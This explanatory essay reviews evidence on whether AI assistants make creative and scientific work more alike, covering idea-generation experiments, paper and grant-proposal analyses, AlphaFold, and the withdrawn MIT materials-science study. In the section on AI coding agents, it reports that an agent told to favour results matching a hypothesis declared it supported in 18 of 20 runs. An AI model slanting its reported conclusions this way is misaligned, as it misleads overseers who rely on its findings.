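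With only about 32 people per group, the study cannot establish that varied plots increase variety, but it does make a rise in similarity as large as the original one unlikely. From the reported figures, the plausible effect of one varied plot on similarity runs from a fall of about 1.4 points to a rise of about 0.4. A bigger weakness is that nobody in the new experiment received the old, uniform plots, so the conclusion depends on comparing two experiments with different participants. Wan and Kalman also did not ask readers to rate the stories, so we don't know whether varied plots improve them as much as uniform ones did. One of Carlos's plots, in which characters learn to talk to aliens through inflatable balloon animals, is distinctive but may not make for a better story.

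### Do people pick the familiar ideas?

Bao and colleagues sent each scientist five AI-generated hypotheses about the puzzle in that scientist's own paper. The scientists rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing they would be to adopt it. Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 (about 6%) took part, and 5,259 of them supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Those who responded resembled those who did not in age, publications, citations and previous use of AI.

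Scientists cared more about how likely a hypothesis was to be true than about how new it was. One extra point for probability raised their willingness to adopt a hypothesis by 0.31 points, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. This preference was strongest in biology and medicine, where a failed experiment can be very expensive. The most cited scientists were a little less willing to adopt AI hypotheses than the least cited, though both groups rated the hypotheses' quality about the same.

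Scientists also favoured hypotheses that resembled their own, even after the analysis adjusted for the hypotheses' quality ratings. Bao and colleagues overstate this effect when they call it the strongest single influence on adoption. Their coefficient of 1.28 describes a move from no similarity to a perfect match. A more realistic difference of 0.1 in similarity adds about 0.13 points, roughly as much as one extra point for novelty.

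This preference may not be a bias. The authors had already studied the puzzle, so an AI hypothesis that resembled theirs may have looked plausible because their data supported it. The preference also doesn't necessarily make scientists more alike. If Ana adopts the suggestion closest to her past work and Ben adopts the one closest to his, each explores less, but the two remain different. The preference for probable ideas seems more likely to cause convergence, since people in the same field tend to agree about what is probable.

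The survey also differs from ordinary use of an assistant. Bao and colleagues sent each scientist the five most distinct hypotheses they could find, with at least two from reasoning models and at least two from other models. A person using one chatbot would see a less varied selection. The scientists also only said what they would adopt, without having to spend a year working on it.

A laboratory might let an AI system choose among the ideas instead. Bao and colleagues had three models rate the hypotheses on the same scales. No model's ratings correlated with the scientists' ratings above 0.35, which means they accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The models gave most ideas similar, fairly high marks. Part of the mismatch may come from the scientists' ratings, because only one author rated each hypothesis and experts often disagree. In peer reviews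 of 26,731 conference submissions, two reviewers agreed about which of two papers was better only 61% of the time.

A model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings identified the more novel of two biology hypotheses 69% of the time, while the best ready-made scoring models performed at about chance on novelty across all fields. But if many laboratories used such a model to filter ideas, they would all see ideas selected by the same fixed standard. Their thinking could then converge, which varied suggestions are supposed to prevent.

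### Traces in published papers

Bao and colleagues also looked for these tendencies in 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. They used a program to find abstracts with no null claims. The share of such abstracts had been falling for years, but it rose in both fields after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and rose more in medicine, where AI is more common. They then computed an embedding for every paper and measured each field's average position and how widely its papers spread around it. Medicine's average moved quickly after 2022, and its spread first grew and then shrank.

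These trends are consistent with AI narrowing research, but they come from a before-and-after comparison. Medical research was also shifting away from the pandemic in those years, which could have moved the field's centre even without AI. Scientists who use a chatbot to polish an abstract may also lose a sentence about a null result that is still in the paper, so the abstracts could have changed more than the research did.

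The team also simulated a field in which AI speeds up research but makes studies share more errors and report fewer null results. The field's knowledge scored 0.47 out of 1 when AI suppressed null results and 0.76 when it did not. The simulation shows how the harm could arise, but the size of that harm depends on the researchers' assumptions.

### Can better tools spread people out?

Researchers have tested only one of these remedies, Wan and Kalman's personas, on people who then did the task themselves. The other remedies have produced more varied lists of suggestions, but nobody has shown that people who receive those lists produce more varied work.

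Deng and colleagues argue that a group of people produces varied ideas because each person knows a different small part of the world. A birdwatcher might think of a hiking app that follows migrating birds, while a software engineer might turn exercise into a game. A language model has learned from millions of such people, but every new conversation draws on the same blend of their knowledge. Models also fixate on their earlier ideas, so once a model has suggested a device that tracks the user's progress, many of its later ideas include tracking too.

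The researchers asked people and GPT-4o for ten fitness products each, one at a time. To imitate the differences between people, they gave each AI session the persona of an ordinary person, such as a college student who loves Zumba. They expected these personas to work better than those of famous innovators, because texts often mention people like Steve Jobs and Elon Musk together, so a model may produce similar ideas for both. The personas made the lists from different sessions differ more from one another, but each list became less varied.

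To counter the narrowing, the researchers had the model write short titles, then revise them to differ more from one another before expanding them into full ideas. The two methods together produced more variety than the human participants did, and the results held for newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows that a model's usual suggestions are much narrower than what it can produce.

Deng and colleagues sorted the products into categories because embeddings can mistake similar wording for similar ideas. A smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71, but two people's suggestions to eat more fruit scored only 0.37. Earlier comparisons based on embeddings may therefore have exaggerated how much less varied AI ideas are than human ones.

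Another approach is to plan the variety in advance. A common way to get varied ideas from a model is to show it earlier answers and ask for something different, but this means generating many ideas twice. In *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026) asked a model once for five broad directions and divided 150 requests equally among them. In each request, they also told the model to make its answer stand out from others it might give. They tested this with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on stories, slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects.

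The method raised the average distance between ideas by 0.13 to 0.25 over plain repeated requests, depending on the model, without lowering automatic quality scores. For GPT-5.4, it processed 1.6 times as much text as plain requests did. A method that showed the model its earlier answers achieved about the same variety but processed 3.7 times as much text as plain requests. The instruction to stand out, used alone, raised the distance by 0.04 to 0.06 with almost no extra computation.

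Greater distance between the embeddings of texts does not always mean more ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their requests for metaphors, for example by telling the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the embeddings became much more varied. Among answers that expressed a recognizable idea, the share expressing the most common one fell from 48% to about 34%. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. Ibrahim and colleagues relied on embeddings, so their gains may partly reflect new wording.

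None of these methods takes account of who receives which idea. Two researchers could each get a varied list and still find the same suggestion at the top. DivAlign, the system that Xu and colleagues propose, tries to prevent this by coordinating suggestions across a whole group:

1. A language model reads a researcher's biography and up to 15 publications, and summarizes what they have worked on, what tools they have built and which problems remain open.
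2. The model uses this profile to propose five research directions.
3. The model scores each direction from 0 to 1 for how well it suits the researcher. The score is the average of three ratings: whether the researcher could carry out the project, whether they understand the area well enough to defend it and whether it would stretch them.
4. The system hands out one direction per researcher and marks down any that resemble a direction someone else has already received.

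The last step takes each candidate's fit and subtracts 0.2 times its similarity to the closest direction already handed out. Suppose Ana's best candidate has a fit of 0.80 but a similarity of 0.90 to Ben's direction, so it scores 0.80 − 0.18 = 0.62. Her second candidate has a fit of 0.78 and a similarity of 0.40, so it scores 0.78 − 0.08 = 0.70. Ana gets the second one, which suits her almost as well and does not duplicate Ben's work.

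Xu and colleagues tested DivAlign on the public profiles of 95 AI researchers. They compared it with a simpler method that gave the model only a biography and a list of publication titles and asked for one idea. DivAlign reduced the average similarity between a direction and its closest neighbour from 0.70 to 0.61. Slightly more than half of this improvement came from coordinating the choices, and the rest from the detailed profiles and the larger pool of candidates. Using a stronger model to generate the candidates did not help, and without coordination it made the directions more alike.

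The coordinated directions kept 99.9% of the fit score that researchers would have got if each had received their best candidate. But an AI model awarded those scores, and the survey of scientists gives good reason to doubt AI ratings of research ideas. Sixteen other researchers compared sets of directions without knowing which method had produced them, and more often preferred DivAlign's for breadth, distinctness and quality. The 95 researchers never judged or used the directions.

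DivAlign also needs a record of what it has suggested to everyone else. A single laboratory could keep one for its own researchers, or an AI company for its customers. But competing laboratories use different assistants and often keep their plans secret, so such a system could not easily stop two of them from starting the same project.

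## Is working scientists' research becoming narrower?

Papers and grant proposals that show signs of AI use cluster more closely around familiar topics. But scientists choose when to use AI, so the clustering may reflect the projects they use it for rather than AI's effect on their ideas. Economists could measure the effect of one AI tool more directly in protein science, where it drew scientists' attention to proteins they had neglected.

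### Forty-five years of papers

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the best-known evidence in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, published in *Nature*. They analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods as well as use them, so the data also exclude most alignment research.

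The researchers trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model than those behind chatbots, to recognise papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts. The first training examples came from eight AI journals and conferences. The researchers then used the trained model to help find other venues that mostly published AI work, and trained it again on papers from those. To check the model, 12 experts labelled 1,320 papers, with three reading each one. Against their labels, the model scored 0.875 out of 1 on F1, a measure that is high only if a classifier misses few AI papers and wrongly flags few others. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total.

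Hao and colleagues then compared how much ground AI papers and other papers cover, using a measure they call knowledge extent:

1. An embedding model turns each paper's title and abstract into a vector of 768 numbers.
2. The researchers draw 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random from the same field.
3. They average the vectors in each set to find its centre, c.
4. They measure the distance from the centre to the farthest paper in the set: KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖.
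5. They repeat this 1,000 times and compare the typical results.

The AI papers' knowledge extent was 4.63% smaller. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

This measure depends entirely on the outermost paper. Five papers at positions 1, 4, 5, 6 and 9 on a line have the same centre (5) and extent (4) as five at 1, 1, 5, 9 and 9, although the second set is much more spread out. Hao and colleagues also computed entropy, which takes every paper into account, and it too was lower for AI papers.

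According to the abstract, AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied by 4.63%". This claim goes beyond the measurement, which compares AI papers with other papers and does not track science as a whole. A thousand AI papers can span a narrow range of topics while the other papers span as wide a range as before. The field would narrow only if AI work replaced more varied work, and AI work makes up 0.75% of all papers, so it can't have replaced much so far.

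Some of the gap would probably appear for any shared technique. Papers that use electron microscopes are likely to be more alike than papers in general, partly because microscopes suit some questions better than others and partly because the abstracts share technical terms. Comparing AI with another widely used technique would show how much of the 4.63% is specific to AI.

Hao and colleagues plausibly attribute the clustering to the availability of data. Scientists need data to train a model, so AI research gathers where data is plentiful. The amount of AI research on a topic was related to how much data was available, but had almost nothing to do with the topic's popularity, citation impact or priority for funders. They worry that AI research will neglect questions about the origins of natural phenomena, for which little data exists.

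### Do AI papers leave scientists talking past one another?

The second main result is that papers citing the same earlier work cite one another less often when that work is AI research. Hao and colleagues found 22% less of this follow-on engagement. For example, if ten papers cite a study, there are 45 pairs among them, and in each pair the later paper could cite the earlier one. If that happens in nine pairs, engagement is 9/45, or 20%. With 22% less engagement, it would happen in seven. Hao and colleagues describe the result as "lonely crowds", in which many people work on a popular topic without building on one another's results.

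However, the papers that cite an AI paper also range more widely. Their knowledge extent, measured from the original paper, was 3.46% larger on average. This suggests a less worrying explanation. A chemist and a geologist who borrow the same image-recognition method have little reason to cite each other, even if neither's research has become narrower.

Hao and colleagues also argue that papers that don't cite each other sometimes duplicate work. Among pairs of papers citing the same study, the closest pair with no citation between them was 76.5% closer in meaning than the closest pair with one. But their sample contained about ten times as many pairs without such a citation (539 million against 52 million), and the closest pair in a much larger group will tend to be closer simply because there are more pairs to choose from.

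### What AI does for the individual scientist

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year, received 4.84 times as many citations and led their first project 1.37 years earlier. Their teams were smaller, mainly because they included fewer junior scientists, an average of 1.99 compared with 2.89 in teams that did not use AI.

Much of the difference in output could arise even if AI helped no one. Hao and colleagues count anyone who has published an AI paper as an AI scientist, and people who publish more have more chances to qualify. Suppose one paper in a hundred uses AI, whoever writes it. A scientist with 60 papers then has a 45% chance of having at least one AI paper, while a scientist with five has a 5% chance. As a group, the AI scientists would look far more productive. The study found that the advantage persisted among scientists with similar early careers, and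 it argues that AI itself contributes to the advantage. But careers that begin alike can diverge for many reasons, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

The study also provides little evidence about AI assistants. It mainly covers decades of conventional machine learning, and the most common methods it found include principal component analysis, a statistical technique from 1901, as well as language models. Results from 2023 onwards look similar, but Hao and colleagues call that part of the analysis preliminary. Their classifier also misses AI use that a title or abstract doesn't mention. A biologist who asks ChatGPT for ten hypotheses, tests one in the lab and writes an ordinary abstract would be in the comparison group.

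*Claims about AI and science* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, advises readers to treat the figures as specific to their context and adds that the smaller range of topics and weaker engagement need not be bad. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that papers using AI score higher on two measures of novelty and attract more citations, although the size of the advantage depends on how scientists use AI. This does not contradict Hao and colleagues' findings because, as with the short stories in Doshi and Hauser's study, each paper can be more novel while the papers as a group are more alike.

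### Grant proposals written with language models

In *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to the use of an assistant. They examined applications to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most fields of science, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. Two large universities gave them about 1,600 NSF proposals and 4,100 NIH proposals, including rejected ones, which researchers rarely get to see. They added the public abstracts of 57,000 NSF awards and 74,000 NIH awards. All the projects had start dates between 2021 and 2025.

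Applicants seldom reveal whether they used a language model, so Qian and colleagues estimated it from word frequencies. They took 6,000 abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT, and had GPT-3.5 reduce each one to bullet points and then expand it again. This showed which words the model uses more often than scientists do. Suppose "crucial" appears in 2% of human sentences and 12% of the model's sentences. If it appears in 4% of the sentences in a new batch of abstracts, the estimated share of AI-modified sentences, α, is:

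α = (4 − 2) / (12 − 2) = 20%

The method combines many words and estimates the share of AI-modified text as the value that makes the observed sentences most probable. The estimates rose sharply from 2023. Individual abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no AI-modified text and the other with about 10–15%.

Qian and colleagues then measured how distinctive each abstract was. They computed its average semantic distance from everything the same agency had funded in the previous year and ranked the abstract from 0 to 100 against that year's other abstracts. A low rank means the project resembles projects the agency recently funded.

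Cautious scientists might use AI more and also propose safer projects. To account for this, Qian and colleagues compared proposals by the same investigator, checking whether those with more AI text were closer to recently funded work. They also adjusted for the year, the field and the amount of funding. Only people with at least two grants in the data can be compared this way, so the result may not hold for newcomers applying for their first.

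Abstracts with more AI text were less distinctive in all four datasets. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI use went with a drop in distinctiveness of about 5 points among NSF awards and about 4 among NIH awards. An award in the middle of the ranking would therefore move from 50 to about 45 or 46. When investigators used more AI, they did not move further from their own earlier topics, but they proposed work closer to what the agency already liked.

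Text from language models tends to sound alike, but there is good evidence that this did not produce the drop by itself. Qian and colleagues tested this with the abstracts that GPT-3.5 had rewritten. The rewriting changed the wording a great deal but kept the scientific content, and on average the new versions were almost exactly as distinctive as the originals. Few of the creativity experiments included this check.

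The link between AI text and less distinctive proposals doesn't show that AI changed anyone's ideas. A scientist might write her most unusual proposal herself because she cares about it, and use a model to save time on a routine extension of an earlier project. The routine proposal would have more AI text and be less distinctive, even if the model only helped with the wording. Qian and colleagues raise this possibility and describe their findings as associations, not causal effects. The results were broadly similar when Claude or Llama supplied the reference text instead of GPT-3.5, but with Gemini the link to distinctiveness was no longer statistically significant. Qian and colleagues suggest that this is because few applicants were using Gemini in 2023.

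### Who benefits from a safer proposal?

At NIH, proposals with high AI use were about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded than those with low use, again comparing proposals from the same investigator. Projects with more AI text in their abstracts also produced about 5% more papers, but not clearly more papers among the most cited 5% in their field. Qian and colleagues found no link between AI use and funding or publications at NSF. The universities supplied far fewer NSF proposals, so the study could have missed a modest link with funding there.

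Qian and colleagues speculate that one reason for the difference is that NIH reviewers favour projects that look feasible and build on earlier results. If so, NIH applicants have a personal reason to write proposals that resemble past winners, even if this narrows the range of research the agency funds. James Evans, who worked on the study with Hao, called the general difficulty a "public goods problem" in a radio report by WYSO (2026). A field may stop exploring if all its scientists let AI suggest directions, even though it does no harm when only one of them does.

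### AlphaFold and the neglected proteins

In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found a case in which AI spread researchers out. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, which helps explain what the protein does. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. AlphaFold2, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order of those molecules. In July 2021, researchers suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted shapes.

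The release created something close to a natural experiment. Experiments had already determined the shapes of about 8% of the proteins in a large curated database, so predictions added little for those proteins but provided new information about the rest. Hill and Stein followed 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024 and compared how fast research on the two groups grew, excluding papers whose purpose was to determine a shape.

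Hill and Stein compared growth rates because the solved proteins started with roughly ten times as many papers or more. If papers about solved proteins rose from 100 to 110 a year and papers about unsolved ones rose from 10 to 13.4, the two groups would have grown by factors of 1.10 and 1.34. Research on unsolved proteins would then have risen by 1.34/1.10 − 1, or about 22%, relative to research on solved ones. The actual estimates were between 16% and 25%, depending on how they counted papers about several proteins, and reached 35–40% by 2024. Before the release, the two groups had been growing at similar rates.

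Papers about previously unsolved proteins were about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold by 2024, which suggests that AlphaFold caused the shift, although another event in 2021 could in principle have done so. The estimates shrink to between 7% and 17% if proteins fairly similar to an already solved one also count as solved, but they remain clearly above zero.

The shift does not appear to have reached medicine. Hill and Stein found no increase in early drug experiments on the newly predicted proteins, although their estimates are imprecise. Researchers may first need to learn what a protein does and whether it plays a part in a disease.

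Hill and Stein addressed a better question than the comparison of AI papers with other papers did. They counted all research on each protein, whether or not it used AI, so they could see whether the field had changed direction. Their result shows that AI does not always pull scientists towards topics they already know well, though it does not refute the finding of Hao and colleagues about AI papers in general.

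### What kind of tool widens a field?

Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, also studied AlphaFold, using 245,396 protein structures that researchers had determined by experiment. The share of structures from new kinds of protein had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but it stopped falling after AlphaFold's release. By late 2024, the share was 4.4 points above the earlier trend. The change was concentrated in papers that cited AlphaFold and among proteins for which its predictions were reliable.

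In their model, a scientist picks the project with the highest expected payoff, which is the chance of success times the value of a discovery, minus the cost. A tool's effect on this choice depends on which projects' chances of success it improves most. In an invented example, a discovery about a familiar protein is worth 10, one about a neglected protein is worth 25, and either project costs 2.

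| | Familiar protein: chance of success | Familiar protein: expected payoff | Neglected protein: chance of success | Neglected protein: expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60% | 4.0 | 10% | 0.5 |
| Tool that helps most with neglected proteins | 66% | 4.6 | 30% | 5.5 |
| Tool that helps most with familiar proteins | 90% | 7.0 | 11% | 0.75 |

Without AI, the scientist studies the familiar protein. The first tool, which Sun and colleagues call "frontier-expanding", triples her chance of success with the neglected protein, so she switches to it. The second tool, which they would call "data-reinforcing", improves her chances with both proteins but makes the familiar one even more attractive than the neglected one. A tool can therefore narrow the field even if it makes every project easier.

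AlphaFold fits the first pattern because its predictions were about as reliable for unsolved proteins as for solved ones, and researchers needed them only for the unsolved ones. It also widened the use of an older technique, molecular replacement, in which the known shape of a similar protein serves as a template for interpreting X-ray data. The technique had favoured proteins with well-studied relatives, but researchers could now use AlphaFold's predictions as templates. Hill and Stein found that, among proteins with no similar known structure, use of the technique rose by 21 percentage points after AlphaFold's release, from just under half of cases.

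AlphaFold also differs from a research assistant because it leaves the choice of what to study to the scientist. It supplied information about a vast number of proteins without recommending any of them, whereas a chatbot that answers "What should I study next?" makes part of that choice.

None of these studies measured where language models most improve a scientist's chances of success. Models are trained on far more text about popular topics, which suggests that they help most with familiar work. But a model that explains the basics of a new field in an afternoon could let scientists take on a project far from their own field that they would never have attempted otherwise. The effect may depend on whether the model proposes projects or helps with one the scientist has already chosen.

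### AI agents that analyse the same data

Narrowing can also affect methods. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues tested this in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026). They used a question that 73 research teams had already studied using the same data, which was whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as unemployment benefits. They gave the task to two AI agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, 20 times each. The agents planned the analysis, wrote the code and drew a conclusion without human help.

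Most of the agents' estimates were close to the human teams'. To compare the methods, Alizadeh and colleagues recorded 174 possible choices, such as which countries to include, and computed the Jaccard similarity of each pair of analyses. This is the number of choices the two analyses share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If each analysis includes four choices and they share three, the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6.

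Claude Code's analyses were about as varied as the human ones, with a typical similarity of roughly 0.45 in both groups. Codex's were much more alike, at 0.70. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the human teams' diversity, but that conclusion fits the number of analyses (about 18 per run, against 16 per team) better than their content. Both agents varied less than the human teams in their choice of countries. Five of the 20 human teams in the comparison included Eastern Europe, compared with two of Claude Code's 20 runs and one of Codex's.

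If 20 laboratories used Codex for this analysis, their methods would probably be more alike than if they had worked independently. With Claude Code, the overall variety of methods might change little, although both agents could leave out the same countries. The experiment can't show what happens when a person directs the agent or rejects its plan. Because every agent was given the same question, it also can't show whether AI narrows the questions scientists ask.

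Varied methods also don't guarantee a sound conclusion. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to select the results that best matched the hypothesis, Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but it declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2. Anyone overseeing the work who read only the conclusions would have gotten the wrong answer.

### Scientific monocultures

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), published before most of this evidence existed, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned more broadly that science that relies heavily on AI might produce more papers while becoming more vulnerable to error. They compared it to a field planted with a single crop, which can be very productive but can be wiped out by one pest.

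They describe two kinds of monoculture. In a monoculture of knowing, scientists favour the questions and methods that suit AI, and other approaches decline. There is now some evidence for this part of the argument. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers cluster in areas with plentiful data, and Qian and colleagues found that AI-written proposals were closer to what agencies had recently funded. The trends Bao and colleagues found in medical papers are also consistent with it. But none of these studies shows that AI caused the pattern, and AlphaFold is a clear exception.

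In a monoculture of knowers, AI replaces people with different backgrounds and viewpoints, and scientists mistake its output for a neutral view. There is much less evidence on this, but one result from Alizadeh and colleagues is relevant. Human teams that opposed immigration reported slightly more negative effects, on average, than neutral teams did. When the researchers told AI agents to hold anti-immigration views, the agents changed some of their methods, but their average estimates stayed the same. Telling a model to adopt a viewpoint may therefore not reproduce how people with that viewpoint do research. That might be welcome here, since few people want a scientist's politics to affect the estimate. It would matter more if the missing viewpoint would have helped someone notice a flaw.

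Finally, Messeri and Crockett suggest that scientists who rely on AI may think they understand a subject more deeply than they do. They may also believe they are exploring every plausible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI can help them test. Publication records can't show whether scientists hold these mistaken beliefs. Researchers would have to ask scientists how much of a problem they think they have covered and compare the answers with what the scientists actually considered, which none of these studies did.

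## What did the withdrawn materials-science study claim, and what can replace it?

Publication records don't show how scientists divide their time between inventing ideas and judging them. For about six months, an experiment in a company laboratory seemed to provide that information. It suggested that AI shifts researchers towards judging ideas and that people with good judgement benefit most. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) disowned the study in May 2025, and none of its numbers can support a conclusion about AI in either direction. Surveys and usage records now address some of the same questions, but no credible field experiment seems to have replaced it.

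### The claims

In *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at MIT, described an experiment at a large, unnamed US company. According to the paper, the company gave 1,018 scientists in 221 teams an AI tool for designing materials. Scientists would enter the properties they wanted, such as how much a material should bend light, and the tool would propose chemical structures likely to have them. The company supposedly introduced the tool in three waves from May 2022 and chose at random which teams went first, so the teams still waiting could serve as a control group.

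The paper claimed that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, which led to 39% more patent filings and 17% more product prototypes. It also claimed that AI took over 57% of idea generation, and that scientists spent more time deciding which of its suggestions to test. Toner-Rodgers said these findings about scientists' work came from 1.6 million log entries about daily tasks, which a language model had sorted into idea generation, judgement and experimentation.

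The best scientists supposedly almost doubled their output because they could recognise promising candidates, while the bottom third gained little. In a survey, 82% said they were less satisfied with their work, citing reduced creativity and unused skills.

Unlike the short creativity experiments, the withdrawn study seemed to follow professional scientists for two years, with random assignment and real products as an outcome. For anyone planning to have people oversee AI research, it seemed to provide direct evidence that an overseer's ability to tell good proposals from bad determines how useful the AI's help is.

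That idea is plausible even without data, which may have made the paper easier to believe. Suppose two scientists each design 20 materials a year and test them all. One in ten works, so each scientist finds two. An AI tool then gives each of them 100 candidates, of which ten work, but each can still test only 20. One scientist picks at random and again finds two. The other picks candidates that are three times as likely to work, and finds six.

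Before the tool, both scientists tested every candidate they had, so their judgement made no difference. It would also make no difference with the tool if they could afford to test all 100 candidates. Whether good judges benefit most therefore depends on how scarce tests are, which researchers can learn only from real data.

### How the study fell apart

Dugan and Lahart reported in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* (*Wall Street Journal*, November 2025) that the paper had impressed two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, although it contradicted what each of them expected of AI. In January 2025, the computer scientist Charles Elkan wrote to them questioning the paper's integrity. The tool seemed to him too advanced for its supposed date, and he could not see why a company would keep such a success secret.

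Elkan knew of only two US materials companies with so many scientists, 3M and Corning. Both told Dugan and Lahart that they had not run the experiment or shared data with Toner-Rodgers. Corning had also filed a complaint about a web domain containing its name, and a United Nations agency found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it.

Earlier drafts conflicted with the final paper too. The reported number of teams fell from 421 in April 2024 to 221 in September, and AI's reported share of idea generation fell from more than three-quarters to 57%. Toner-Rodgers told other students that the data were real and that he had faked only the agreement to use them.

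In *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), MIT said that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. Privacy rules prevented it from publishing the results of its review. MIT asked the preprint server to mark the paper as withdrawn and contacted the journal that was considering it. Acemoglu and Autor also said that nobody should rely on the findings. The paper is now withdrawn, although copies of the first version still circulate.

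Some of the problems were visible from the start. The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a blog post by a writer with a background in materials science, points out that very few companies employ a thousand people to discover materials, and even fewer would spread them so evenly across metals, polymers, ceramics and biomaterials. The results were also suspiciously clean, with a clear improvement on every outcome.

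The blogger also objected that the paper measured quality by how close a material came to its target properties. Companies often care more about whether a material is durable, cheap and easy to make. Another objection, that no single scale of novelty can cover such different materials, is weaker because the paper applied its scale only to crystals.

One error can be spotted without any knowledge of chemistry. To show that the three waves of scientists were similar at the start, the paper reported the largest gap between them on each trait, in standard deviations. Specialists in metals made up 34% of the first two waves and 20% of the third, and the paper put this gap at 0.04. But the standard deviation of a yes-or-no trait is at most about 0.5, so a gap of 14 percentage points must be at least 0.14/0.5 = 0.28 standard deviations. This may have been an honest mistake, but it concerned the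 random assignment that all the results depended on.

By then the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service were among those that had cited the paper, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*. Google DeepMind's essay *A new golden age of discovery* (2024) predates MIT's statement, but a copy from June 2025 still links to the paper. A reader who finds the 44% figure in an older report may not know that it comes from a withdrawn study.

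### Does AI make scientists more productive?

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, report a joint study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT's FutureTech research group. They combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. On average, they reported saving almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

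A survey of users cannot show that AI caused them to discover more. Each scientist had to estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI, and the survey had no comparison group to check those estimates against. Saving time also does not necessarily lead to more discoveries, since a scientist could spend the extra hours on a better experiment or on a paper that adds little. Hall adds in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

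A study from OpenAI has similar limits. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers. 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, adds that the team surveyed 251 of these scientists, who estimated that they worked about 1.9 times as fast with AI at the same quality. Another Chinese report, 许's *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (2026), quotes Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who doubts such figures because people are bad at judging their own productivity and AI enthusiasts are even worse at it.

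Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions with Claude. Such records can show what scientists ask for, but not what they would have achieved without Claude. All three studies also involve companies that sell the tools being studied.

Evidence from materials science mostly concerns what the tools can do. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Materials Science and Engineering* (2026) describes laboratories that plan and run experiments automatically, and GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicts which crystals would be stable. The review equates GNoME's output with about 800 years of discovery by hand. But a predicted crystal may be impossible to make, or useless. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), quoted in a footnote in Toner-Rodgers's own paper, examined the DeepMind structures and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible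 and useful.

Yolanda Gil gives a fair summary in a news story that appears on The Lowdown Blog as *Science PhD's Double Outperformance of AI But Embrace It For Research* (2026). Gil, who leads the AI Index, a yearly report on the state of AI, says there is not yet much evidence that AI makes scientists more productive, but she thinks it must help somehow because they would riot if they lost it. Hill and Stein's study of AlphaFold comes closer to an experiment than any of the surveys, but it shows which proteins scientists chose to study, not how much more they achieved with the tool.

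### Does AI turn researchers into judges?

No credible field experiment seems to have tested this in an industrial laboratory, in materials science or any other field. The surveys do suggest that AI produces ideas faster than scientists can test them. About 44% of the scientists in the study by Codreanu and colleagues said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection. About 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, compared with about 25% whose backlog had shrunk. If scientists can test only a few ideas, as in the example of the two scientists, their choice of ideas matters more.

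But a longer queue is not evidence that scientists spend more time choosing, or that they choose well. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the team did not look at the quality of the hypotheses. Codreanu suspects that many are worth considering, but a backlog could also grow because AI has filled it with weak ideas that nobody has had time to reject.

Scientists spend a good deal of time checking AI's work. Hall reports that 89% of those who save time with AI use more than a tenth of the saved time to check its output, and 46% use more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes. 许 reports that about 45% of respondents in the OpenAI survey said the need to check or correct answers limited AI's value.

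However, checking whether an answer is correct is a different task from choosing which idea to pursue, and Toner-Rodgers's claim was about choosing. A scientist could verify every line of an AI-written analysis and still let the AI decide what to analyse. In some fields, the two tasks also happen in different places. Codreanu points out that a mathematician can check a proof by reading it, while a biologist may have to test a predicted protein function in a living system.

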